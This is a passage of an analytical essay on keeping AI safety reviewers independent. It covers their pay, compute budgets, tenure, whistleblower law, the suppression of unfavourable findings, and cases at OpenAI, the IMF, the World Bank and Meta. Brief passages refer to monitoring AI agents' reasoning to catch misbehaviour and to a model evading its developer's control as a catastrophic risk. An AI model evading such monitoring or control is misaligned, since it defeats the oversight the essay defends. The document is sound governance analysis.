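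A company could go further and pay its safety staff in cash or a diversified fund instead of its own shares. Reviewers would then lose less money by reporting a flaw, but the best might leave if this also meant lower pay than in the product unit. Paying them this way would also remove the useful part of share ownership, which is that reviewers lose money if a hidden flaw comes out. I expect protection against forfeiture to do more good with fewer drawbacks.

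Safety teams need a budget of computing time as well as money. Testing a large AI model requires the same expensive chips that research teams use to train the next one, so every hour of testing uses time that could go to training. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of the model itself as the most expensive kind, partly because they need dedicated equipment and repeated tests. When chips are short, a safety team may therefore have to give up the most direct evidence about a model first.

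Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping future AI systems under control. When he resigned in May 2024, he said the team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's computing power. His account is one side of a dispute about priorities, and the team did long-term research rather than review releases. But the case shows that a promised share of resources does little for a team that cannot enforce the promise.

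The inequality assumes that the reviewer already knows about the problem. A team without enough computing time may never find it, and so has nothing to conceal. The Gujarat auditors show the risk of underfunding, because they kept filing reports when the fee didn't cover the measurements. If the team of twelve has the budget for only half of its planned tests, its report should list the tests it did not run, so that readers don't mistake missing evidence for evidence of safety.

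Fixing the safety review team's computing time before anyone knows how the model performs would prevent research leaders from cutting it in response to a bad early result. The team would also not have to ask for computing time as a favour in the busiest weeks before launch. The board could approve the amount, as the IMF's Board approves its evaluators' budget. This would be especially useful at OpenAI, where one vice president oversees both safety and research and may have to choose between them.

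Moves between safety and product teams are harder to regulate. A complete ban would keep experienced engineers out of safety work, and safety researchers who join a product team may make its models safer. But a reviewer who wants to join the team whose model they are reviewing has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor in a training post.

A company could require reviewers to disclose any talks about a job with a team they review, and to stop reviewing that team's work while the talks continue. It could also make them wait a year before joining a team they had reviewed. The wait would make the job less attractive as a reward for a lenient review, although a patient reviewer might still want it.

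The company could also give each new model a different lead reviewer, who would begin by rerunning a random sample of the previous reviewer's tests. Like the new loan officer in Argentina, the new reviewer would have little to lose by reporting an old mistake. The arrangement would work badly if the two reviewers were close friends or both answered to an executive who wanted to keep the mistake hidden, so someone outside the product side should choose the sample and see the results first.

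## Protection from dismissal and reorganisation

Reviewers who write an unfavourable report may be denied promotion or lose their jobs. A reviewer has security of tenure if the people under review cannot dismiss them, cut their term short or move them to other work because of the reviewer's findings. A review team has security of tenure if those people cannot close it, merge it into another team or take away its tasks. Most written rules protect only the head of the team.

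Suppose the executive in charge of a team of twelve safety reviewers needs the board's consent to dismiss any of them. The executive can still reorganise the team a week before a launch, moving seven reviewers to the product unit and five to a research group. This does not need the board's consent because nobody is dismissed. The reviewers all keep their salaries, but nobody finishes the safety report.

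OpenAI has reorganised its safety teams several times. In May 2024 the two leaders of its Superalignment team left, and OpenAI disbanded the team, saying it was spreading the work across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* reported that in July OpenAI moved the head of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, to a job on AI reasoning. The next head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the post in 2025, and by then several teams shared the preparedness work, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*.

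These moves don't show that OpenAI wanted to silence anyone. Candela wanted to return to hands-on technical work, and OpenAI said that Madry would keep working on safety. A company can also have good reasons to break up a central risk team, because warnings may simply pile up there, as The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* points out. But Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a familiar sequence at Meta, Google and Twitter: executives lose interest in a safety team and cut its funding, some members complain publicly, and the company eliminates the team in a reorganisation. This is a journalist's impression, not a count of cases, but it is plausible because a company can reorganise a team without accusing anyone of anything.

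A board could protect a team by requiring its own approval for any closure, merger or large cut. But the field changes so fast that there is a real risk of the team outliving its usefulness. A less restrictive rule would let executives reorganise freely but require the same reviewers to finish any review already under way. Executives would then gain much less by breaking up a team to stop a report.

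### Fixed terms and board approval

The IMF protects the Director of its Independent Evaluation Office with a single long term. Under the office's policy, the Executive Board appoints the Director for six years and cannot renew the appointment, though it can extend it by up to one year in exceptional circumstances. The Director cannot join the IMF's regular staff afterwards. Unlike members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the Director therefore has no reason to please anyone in the hope of a second term or a later job in an IMF department.

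The Board can end the Director's six-year appointment at any time, and the policy does not limit the grounds. The Director is well protected from the IMF's management but not from the Board, whose decisions the office often evaluates. A dismissal soon after a harsh report would look bad, which gives the Director some protection. The Director is also barred from later joining the IMF's regular staff, but apparently not from doing consultancy work or taking a post with one of the governments represented on the Board.

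An outside panel proposed a similar rule for the World Bank in 2015. According to Bretton Woods Project's *The World Bank’s Independent Evaluation Group*, it recommended that the director-general who leads the Bank's evaluators serve a single five-year term and take no job anywhere in the World Bank Group afterwards. The Bank's 1974 arrangement had already ruled out a later job in normal circumstances, so the proposal would mainly have made that ban stricter and ended reappointment.

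Single terms have two drawbacks. The institution loses a good head just when that person knows it best, and it cannot use the prospect of renewal to get better work from a poor one. The IMF's Board can dismiss a bad Director, which addresses the second problem but weakens the protection of a good one. Under the job ban, an IMF economist of 45 who became Director would be giving up an IMF career for six years' work, so the post will appeal more to outsiders and to people close to retirement.

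Internal auditors rely on board approval instead, so the head of audit can stay as long as the board is satisfied. This lets good heads stay, and the board can remove a bad one without waiting for a term to end. But the board may hear about the head's performance mainly from executives, who have their own reasons to complain about an auditor. Executives can also make the job so unpleasant that the head resigns. And a head who stays for fifteen years may become too friendly with them.

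For an AI developer, requiring board approval to dismiss the head of safety review seems the more urgent protection, because a chief executive could otherwise remove the head at a critical moment. A single term of perhaps three or four years would be a useful addition. Six years is a long time in this industry, and a ban on all later work at the company would deter many of the few people qualified for the job.

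None of these rules directly protects staff below the head. At the IMF, these staff have some indirect protection because they take instructions only from the Director. The three researchers in the best-known recent dispute had no comparable public protection.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or on making its models follow human intentions. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, the outside organisations that examined OpenAI's records of the incident. Balesni was also working on OpenAI's commitments to keep its models monitorable, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning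 well enough to catch misbehaviour. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for pacing.

The three gave their accounts on X on 8 October. The Indian Express (2026) reproduces Korbak's post, which says that a security guard took Korbak's badge after a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety. Korbak was told that the reason was "the way I communicated with METR", but was given no details and nothing in writing. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was part of the job. Korbak believes the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

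Balesni wrote that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email, but that she had been given access for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, according to the researchers' joint letter, she told an executive when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive message.

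OpenAI's account is much less specific. In its first statement, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, it accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies and a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They said that OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes and has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by KJZZ, that each of the three had broken policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

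Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute. OpenAI has not shown which policies the researchers broke, what information they mishandled or who received it. The researchers say they dealt with outsiders in coordination with board members and senior executives, but have not produced messages or a named witness to confirm it. They also have not shown that their safety warnings caused the dismissals. METR, which might know what Korbak shared with it, declined to comment.

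The dismissed researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's board members, Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety assessors, to keep its models monitorable, and to let its researchers talk openly with outside experts. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with those experts, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Their main recommendations did not include getting their jobs back. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations.

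The researchers' fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to step back from METR has not come true so far. In November, the company announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors. The agreements are good evidence that OpenAI still wanted outside reviewers, but they don't explain why the company dismissed the people who had been working with them.

### How much the case can prove

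The dismissals look suspicious partly because there have been similar disputes at OpenAI. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team who had sent the board a memo about security. According to *OpenAI #8*, the main official reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers, but Aschenbrenner said the company had told him the memo was why he was fired rather than warned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

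The pattern has an innocent explanation too. Researchers who worry most about safety probably talk to outsiders more, which gives them more chances to annoy their managers and to break confidentiality rules. A company could therefore dismiss an unusual number of outspoken researchers without punishing any of them for speaking out. But it could also enforce those rules more strictly against critics than against other employees. To tell these apart, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who mishandled similar information, which it has not published.

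OpenAI's other behaviour at the time was mixed. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company paused training of its most capable models on 25 September and announced three days later that it would not release its newest one because of safety concerns. Both steps went against its commercial interests, which is some evidence against the claim that it wanted to silence its safety staff. But on 29 September The New York Times reported that, to keep releases on schedule, executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing.

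The case cannot show whether OpenAI retaliated against its reviewers, but it does expose a weakness in the procedure. As far as the public knows, the company investigated the researchers, judged them and then defended its own judgement. OpenAI did not mention any check by the board's Safety and Security Committee in its statement of 9 October. If the committee examined the evidence, the company could have said so without revealing anything private.

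The dismissals may discourage other reviewers even if they were justified. An OpenAI researcher who read both accounts would learn that contact with an outside evaluator might lead to dismissal, but not what kind of contact was forbidden, so the safest response would be to share less. The researchers said in their letter that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, though that is their impression and nobody appears to have measured it.

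A board committee could reduce both problems by confirming any dismissal of a safety reviewer before it takes effect. The committee would see the evidence in confidence and hear from the reviewer without managers present. This would take time from busy directors and keep a reviewer who really had leaked secrets on the payroll for longer, though the company could suspend that person's access in the meantime. If the company's evidence were strong, the committee's confirmation would also give colleagues a better reason to believe the company.

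### What whistleblower law covers

OpenAI could once put pressure on employees even after they left. According to the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Willison, its exit agreement banned former employees from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the ban existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity. Kokotajlo's refusal put nearly $2 million at risk, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sam Altman said that the company removed the clauses in May 2024, The Decoder reported.

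Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in June 2024 that whistleblower laws gave them little help. Those laws usually protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. The table compares it with the California and New York whistleblower laws that apply to every industry.

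| Law | Who has protection | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of the state's frontier AI rules | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, or covered colleagues with authority to investigate |
| California's general law | Employees | A breach of the law | Government and law enforcement agencies, managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate |
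| New York's general law | Employees and independent contractors | A breach of the law, or a substantial and specific danger to the public | Supervisors and public bodies |

SB 53 does not protect disclosures to an outside evaluator such as METR, because private nonprofits are not on its list of recipients. It does not protect posts on X either. A federal body that tests AI models would probably count as a "federal authority", although the law does not define the term. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law also does not protect outside evaluators themselves. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill before it passed, according to a California Assembly analysis, even though AI companies often hire contractors to test their models.

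The three researchers might still have a claim. Korbak says the warnings about monitoring came months before the dismissal, and a warning to a manager can count as a protected disclosure. Korbak must have had reasonable cause to believe that the warnings revealed a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the state's rules. The text the California Legislature passed defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model evading its developer's control. A general complaint that models are getting harder to monitor might not be specific enough.

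If the researchers could show that protected warnings probably contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. To meet this demanding standard, the company would have to produce evidence that it has so far kept private. A judge can also issue a temporary order while a case is under way, and must consider the chilling effect on other employees when doing so. But such an order cannot stop a company from dismissing someone for unrelated conduct, which is what OpenAI says it did.

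SB 53 also requires large developers to let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee monthly and share the reports and responses with its officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. This gives a reviewer who has lost an argument with the chief executive a route to the board, which the published safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic do not clearly provide. But this route is too slow for a release due in three weeks. On a small team, managers may also be able to guess who wrote the report, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that the law does not explicitly forbid them from trying to find out.

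The fine for retaliation is $10,000 per violation, a trivial sum for a large frontier developer. The threat of a lawsuit probably matters more, because an employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees.

New York's RAISE Act, an AI law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, won't add to these protections. An earlier version protected employees, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*, but the final law has no whistleblower protections, unlike California's SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Polk. AI staff in New York can still rely on the state's general whistleblower law. That law is more generous than SB 53 in one respect, because a reviewer who fears serious harm to one person doesn't have to argue that fifty are in danger.

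There is no federal whistleblower law specifically for AI. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover current and former employees and independent contractors who report security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Another proposal in Congress would replace state safety laws for frontier AI, including California's SB 53, with federal rules, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). SB 53's existing protections for employees might not survive, depending on the final wording.

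## Whether unfavourable findings get published

Suppose the team of twelve keep their jobs, get the logs and discover that the new model's safeguards fail in 8% of tests, when the product unit had expected 1%. The public will learn this only if a reviewer records the finding, it stays in the draft report, neither the product unit nor the company's lawyers have it removed, and someone publishes the report.

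### Five chances to lose a finding

An unfavourable finding can be dropped, softened or delayed before publication without anyone lying. Suppose a reviewer finds that a model fails in 8% of tests. The reviewer may mention this on a call and never write it down. The lead author may cut it from an overlong draft. The wording may become "can occasionally fail" after the product unit objects that the tests were unrealistic. A lawyer may remove even that, because a customer could quote it in a lawsuit. The executive may hold the finished report until after the launch, when staff are busy with the next model.

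If a finding has a 90% chance of surviving each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of reaching the public is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

A company whose staff nearly always let bad news through would therefore still lose about two findings in five.

Suppose a finding must pass five steps to be published, and each step would pass 90% of all findings. In practice the steps probably aren't independent. If one nervous executive pressures the people at every step, the same findings may fail each time, and as many as 90% could be published. If each step blocks a different tenth of the findings, only half will be. More serious findings probably have a lower chance of passing each step. If that chance were 70% and the steps were independent, only 17% would be published.

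This calculation is more useful for deciding which step to fix. Making one of the five steps perfectly reliable raises the total only from 59% to 66%. But if the lawyers clear just half of the unfavourable findings, the total falls to 33%, and making legal clearance perfectly reliable would double it.

Whether an unfavourable finding gets published depends largely on who holds the evidence, because the holder decides what to record, hand over, keep or remove. If the product unit has the only copy of the test results, it can lose the 8% figure at any stage and nobody can prove that it existed. If the reviewers keep their own dated copy, an auditor could find a later deletion by comparing the two. The IMF's evaluators had no such copy of the Greek records, some of which staff had kept in personal files.

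At the IMF, the people under review can publicly dispute an evaluator's finding but can't edit it. Evaluators must send each draft to the staff for comment, but according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, the evaluators mostly change drafts only to correct facts or clarify a point. Management, and sometimes the staff, can publish a response alongside the report. An AI company could copy this rule at almost no cost.

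### What readers can infer from silence

Readers may learn something even from a report that is never published. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot lie about them. If quality has five grades, a salesman with a grade 5 product will prove it. Buyers then assume that a silent salesman's product is between grades 1 and 4, so a salesman with a grade 4 product gains by proving its grade too. The same reasoning applies to grade 3 and then grade 2, until only a salesman with a grade 1 product has nothing to gain from disclosure. Milgrom showed that if disclosure is free and buyers can detect withholding, they will assume the worst about anything the salesman withholds, and his best response is to disclose everything.

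Rules on publication may be needed because a company can be silent when it has nothing to report, as well as when it has bad news. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) explains, in Dye's model someone with evidence can pretend to have none, and someone without evidence cannot prove it. A company with bad news can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news.

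Suppose a new AI model has a 30% chance of a serious flaw. A safety review has a 60% chance of reaching a result before release, whether or not the flaw exists, and the result is always correct. The company publishes only good results. Readers know all this, and they see no report.

There are two ways to get silence. The review may have reached no result, which has a probability of 0.40. Or it may have found the flaw, which has a probability of 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18. The total is 0.58. A flawed model always produces silence, so the chance of a flaw, given silence, is

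0.30 / 0.58 ≈ 52%

Readers should therefore raise their estimate from 30% to 52%. If they know that a result exists, they can rule out the innocent explanation, and the chance of a flaw is 100%.

| Chance that the review reached a result | Chance of a serious flaw, given silence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 32% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 90% | 81% |
| 100% | 100% |

If a company rarely finishes its safety reviews, outsiders can infer little when it publishes nothing, because it may have no findings to publish. The company may even prefer to keep its reviews slow and underfunded.

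Announcing each review in advance, with a date for the result, would make it harder to withhold unfavourable findings. If the date passes without a report, readers know that something went wrong, and the company has to explain whether the review is unfinished or the result is unwelcome. Someone outside the product unit should confirm the explanation, since the company could claim to need more time when it is withholding a result. The announcement should also list the planned tests. Otherwise the company could publish results only for the tests that the model passed.

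If a company removes a passage from a report and closes up the gap, readers don't know that anything is missing. If it leaves a black bar, they know that a result exists, though they can't be certain it is bad. Suppose that every review reaches a result, that 30% of results are bad, and that the company withholds all the bad results and also, for real security reasons, a fifth of the good ones. The probability that a withheld result is bad is then 0.30/0.44, or about 68%. A company with a good result and a real secret therefore looks worse than it deserves to, so it would gain from letting someone independent check the redaction and vouch for it.

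When a finding is published also matters. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) models the disclosure of dated evidence. The sender releases bad evidence only once it is too old to lower anyone's opinion of the current situation. An AI developer could similarly wait to admit a serious flaw in a model until it has replaced that model. The report would still be worth having, but it would come too late for the people who used the old model.

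All of these models assume alert and suspicious readers, but most people don't notice the absence of a report they never expected. The inferences are therefore more useful to regulators, journalists and large customers, who can keep a list of what a company has promised. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) reviews other reasons disclosure may be incomplete, including its cost.

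### Auditors told to drop findings

The best evidence on how often managers interfere comes from internal audit. Larry Rittenberg, an accounting professor, and Patricia Miller, a partner at Deloitte, surveyed heads of internal audit in North America (494 of them, according to Journal of Accountancy). Wisconsin School of Business' *Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (2015) reports that nearly 55% said someone had directed them at least once to omit or modify an important finding. And 49% said they had been directed not to audit a high-risk area, which prevents any audit findings there.

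A much larger world survey from the same year produced lower figures. Rittenberg reports in *Ethics and Pressure* that 23% of about 10,000 internal auditors of all ranks had been instructed to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding, and another 11% preferred not to answer. Among heads of audit the share was 29%, far below the other survey's 55%. The world survey covered more countries, and its wording about "valid" findings and "significant" changes may have excluded some ordinary arguments over wording. People who had experienced political pressure may also have been more likely to answer a survey about it.

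Neither figure measures how many findings were suppressed, so the 55% does not mean that more than half were. Both surveys covered auditors' past experience rather than individual reports, and an auditor who received an instruction may have refused it. A head of audit who faced pressure over one of 500 findings would count the same as one who faced it every month.

Rittenberg also accepts that some of the pressure comes from honest disagreement about the facts. But when a smaller group described the reasons for the pressure, at least 70% said the finding would have reflected badly on important operational managers.

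Reporting to the board offers limited protection, because the board is sometimes a source of the pressure. Of the heads of audit who had felt pressure, 38% named the chief executive as a source, 12% the board and 6% its audit committee. Among junior auditors, 44% named the internal audit department itself. Rittenberg suggests this may be because inexperienced staff raise trivial issues or write them up badly, and no doubt some do. Heads of audit may also pass on pressure from the chief executive, so that junior auditors see only their own boss asking for a finding to be changed.

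Some managers prefer not to know about problems. In slides about the research, Miller describes a chief executive who, on a lawyer's advice, refused to meet the head of audit so as to avoid direct knowledge of a problem. Another executive gave the chief executive and the board their own reassuring version of events before the auditor presented the findings.

The surveys are more than ten years old, but the problem persists. In ITWeb's *Protect internal auditors now* (2025), the South African auditors' institute says it has received reports of intimidation and pressure to conceal critical findings.

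### A delayed paper at the World Bank

In 2020 the World Bank was slow to publish *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers, 2020), a paper on what happens to its aid. The three economists, one of whom worked at the Bank, compared World Bank payments to 22 of the most aid-dependent countries with bank deposits abroad. According to ProMarket's *The World Bank's Papergate*, in a quarter when a country received aid worth 1% of its national income, its deposits in offshore havens rose by 3.4% compared with those of a country receiving none. Its deposits in other foreign financial centres didn't change. *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* puts the implied leakage at around 7.5% of the aid.

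The Economist reported that the paper passed a demanding internal review in November 2019 but that higher officials then blocked it. The magazine linked the dispute to the departure of the Bank's chief economist, Penny Goldberg, though Rappler noted that she had announced a return to academia. Niels Johannesen of the University of Copenhagen put a draft on his own website, and the Bank published the final version within hours.

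The World Bank (2020) attributed the delay to ordinary quality control. It said that the paper had gone through several reviews and "was improved as a result", and that the Bank fully supported independent research, including on illicit money. It added that it publishes almost 400 working papers a year, often as unfinished work meant to stimulate discussion.

Both accounts could be partly true, since officials can both improve a paper and delay its release. But the last point weakens the Bank's account, because a series meant for unfinished work shouldn't need several rounds of polishing. The statement also did not address the claim that senior officials blocked publication after the paper passed its review. Andersen and colleagues published a version in the *Journal of Political Economy*, a leading journal, in 2022, so the research can't have been very weak, although they may have improved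 it further by then.

The paper became public because Johannesen, one of its authors, had a copy and worked outside the World Bank. ProMarket concluded that censorship is impossible if even one person who knows the secret is free to speak. That seems too optimistic. Even Johannesen had something to lose, because he relied on World Bank data for other projects, and a team made up entirely of employees may have nobody as free to speak as he was.

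### Confidentiality and privilege in the Bridge inquiry

The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that invests in private companies, held a minority stake in Bridge International Academies, a chain of for-profit schools. In February 2020, investigators from IFC's complaint office, the Compliance Advisor Ombudsman (CAO), visited Nairobi and heard allegations of serial sexual assaults on pupils at a Bridge school. The CAO reports directly to IFC's board, so it formally had good organisational independence.

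In its appraisal of the case, CAO (2020) expected to finish the investigation by December 2021. According to a follow-up report by CAO (2025), the board approved IFC's plan of action on 13 March 2024. The investigation report became public the next day. The investigators had found that IFC received reports of child sexual abuse while it was an investor, and that it could have acted on them earlier and more forcefully. Urgewald's *IFC Response to Child Sexual Abuse Investigation Fails Survivors; Evades Responsibility* (2024) criticised IFC's response to the report on the day it was released.

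Much of the argument since then has been about a confidentiality agreement that IFC and Bridge made in mid-2020. The Intercept's *Neutralize Adler* (2023) reports that the agreement gave the investigators access to Bridge's records but barred them from disclosing almost any of the contents, and that it could also cover information derived from those records. The official who handled the investment said the only motive was to get the investigators what they needed, because Bridge refused to hand over critical information without a promise of secrecy. The complaint office replied that IFC had made the agreement without involving it and should not make promises that limit what the office may disclose.

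This was a dilemma, because an investigator who insists on publishing everything may be refused access to evidence. But IFC was negotiating over an inquiry into its own conduct, and its interests were closer to Bridge's than to the investigators'. The complaint office should at least have had to agree to the terms. It told The Intercept that it could still investigate thoroughly because it had other sources. According to Accountability Counsel (2025), which represented former pupils, the office also said that the agreement had delayed its work and made it more expensive.

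There were also allegations of pressure on the investigators. The World Bank did not renew the contract of the complaint office's head, who then left. Daniel Adler, the lead investigator, filed a complaint about interference in September 2022, and the office put Adler on leave in August 2023, while the report was still unpublished. Two Bank employees told The Intercept that the Bank had acknowledged in writing that the complaint was one factor in the decision to put Adler on leave. Notes from a call between Bridge and IFC staff in September 2020 include a plan to "neutralize Adler" and a wish to delay matters until Bridge had raised more money, though the notes don't always identify who was speaking. The investigators saw the notes only because an employee had filed them and the office later asked for every document on the investment.

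IFC's board hired the law firm Freshfields to examine whether IFC had obstructed the inquiry. The World Bank's official summary, *Freshfields Concludes External Review of CAO Investigation into IFC Investment* (2025), reports that the firm interviewed witnesses, examined thousands of documents and found no intent to obstruct. It also found that IFC could have cooperated in a more timely, efficient and rigorous way, but that these shortcomings did not affect the investigators' conclusions. Freshfields had far more evidence than any journalist, so its view deserves considerable weight. But even if better cooperation would not have changed the conclusions, the public might have read them sooner. The summary gives no finding on why Adler was on leave.

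Outsiders cannot check the summary against the full report. Critics have repeatedly asked for the report, but Devex's *IFC pledges progress in Bridge case, but transparency debates endure* (2025) reports that the board refused, citing confidentiality and attorney-client privilege, which lets clients keep communications with their lawyers about legal advice secret, even from a court. IFC replied, in Devex's *Pressure mounts on IFC to release report on Bridge sexual abuse case*, that it had followed Freshfields' advice and existing policy, published the key findings and already carried out several of the recommendations.

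Legal privilege is useful because people may not tell their lawyer the truth if they fear the lawyer's notes will become public. But a board needs different documents to restore public trust and to prepare for lawsuits. It could order both a factual report that it promises in advance to publish and legal advice that stays secret. An AI company should likewise decide which of these it wants before it sends a safety incident to a law firm. If it decides only after reading the findings, it will be tempted to keep an unfavourable report secret by calling it legal advice.

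### Who writes down what the board decided

A published finding can still lead to no action if the organisation leaves it out of its record of next steps. When the IMF's Executive Board discusses an evaluation, a document called the "summing up" sets out the Directors' views, and any follow-up starts from it. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office judges that the institution essentially stops considering any issue the summing up leaves out.

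IMF staff write the text that records the Board's reaction to an evaluation. The Secretary's Department drafts it with help from the Strategy, Policy, and Review Department, which speaks for the staff on evaluations. The Secretary's Department answers to the Managing Director, who heads the staff and chairs the Board. The people whose work the evaluators criticised therefore help decide the wording, and the evaluators have no say in it.

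A 2013 outside review recommended giving the drafting to someone neutral, such as the chair of the Board's Evaluation Committee. The staff objected that this would not fit the IMF's structure, in which the head of the staff also chairs the Board. The objection describes the problem accurately but does little to justify the arrangement. The committee kept the arrangement. It agreed that a neutral drafter would not fit the structure, and thought that drafting the text jointly with staff could damage the evaluators' reputation. That worry is reasonable, because the evaluators would share responsibility for a text they didn't control. The committee did suggest that the evaluators receive the draft at the same time as the Directors.

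One safeguard is that Directors can ask for changes, and they occasionally get them. The rule that a silent Director sides with management is also clearer than the earlier practice, when some Directors stayed silent to show that they agreed with an evaluation and the drafters read this as a lack of support. The Managing Director now states a position on every recommendation before the meeting, so Directors know what their silence will support. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office thought the next five summings-up were more accurate. The new rule still favours management, because a busy Director who hasn't read the evaluation supports management by default.

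None of this proves that the staff have distorted a summing up on purpose. The evaluators' account identifies a conflict of interest but gives no example of a finding that disappeared because of it. Still, guarding against the conflict would take little effort. At an AI company, someone who works for the board could write the minutes when directors discuss a safety report, and the reviewers could attach a note if the minutes omit one of their findings.

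### Research at Google, Meta and OpenAI

Technology companies also employ researchers who study the harm their products may do, and disputes over publishing this work go back some years. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added an extra review that required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff about papers on sensitive topics. In at least three cases, managers had asked authors not to present Google's technology in a negative light. The report came weeks after Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, left in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI, said the paper had ignored too much relevant research. His objection may have been fair, but public relations staff seem poorly placed to judge objections of this kind.

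The best-documented recent case is Meta's Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which its researchers and the survey firm Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook for a week. According to a court filing by lawyers for US school districts, those who stopped reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (Dawn, *Meta buried evidence of social media harm*, 2025). Meta called off further work and did not publish the findings. Staff privately told a senior executive that the conclusions were valid, and one employee compared keeping quiet to what the tobacco industry had done. The lawyers allege that Meta later told Congress it had no way to quantify harm to teenage girls.

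Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Its spokesman, quoted in International Business Times UK's *Meta Buried Research Linking Instagram To Teen Harm* (2026), called the study a pilot within a larger research project. He said it found only that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. He also accused the lawyers of picking misleading quotations.

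The scientific objection is serious, because people know whether they have given up Facebook and their expectations can affect how they say they feel. According to the filing, Meta blamed the "existing media narrative" at the time, so it didn't invent this explanation for the trial. But a flawed pilot is normally a reason to run a better study, so much depends on whether Meta carried out the rest of the larger project and what it found. Outsiders can't easily tell, because many of the documents were still under seal in July 2026 and Meta was contesting how much the court should release.

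Two former Meta researchers told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company's lawyers had restricted and edited research on the dangers children face in virtual reality, and that managers had ordered some evidence deleted. Meta called this a false story built from selected documents, and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual reality division since 2022. That number is relevant but doesn't show that the accusation is false, because a company can approve many studies and still edit the unfavourable ones. If the testimony is accurate, some findings were kept out of the research reports themselves, so someone reading the reports would not know that anything was missing.

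The dispute has since gone to trial. In August 2026, lawyers for 29 states accused Meta of covering up research on teenage addiction to Instagram (Kerr, 2026, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*). In October, a court filing disclosed further passages that had been secret. According to *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* (Atkins, 2026), they describe Meta rebuffing its own employees' efforts to study teenagers' health.

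These lawsuits have revealed far more than Meta would have published, but they may also persuade cautious lawyers at other companies that it is safer not to research their products' risks. Four states are seeking up to $1.4 trillion from Meta, close to its whole market value, and some of the most damaging evidence comes from its own researchers. Laws that require companies to assess their risks, as California's does for large AI developers, reduce the temptation to avoid such research.

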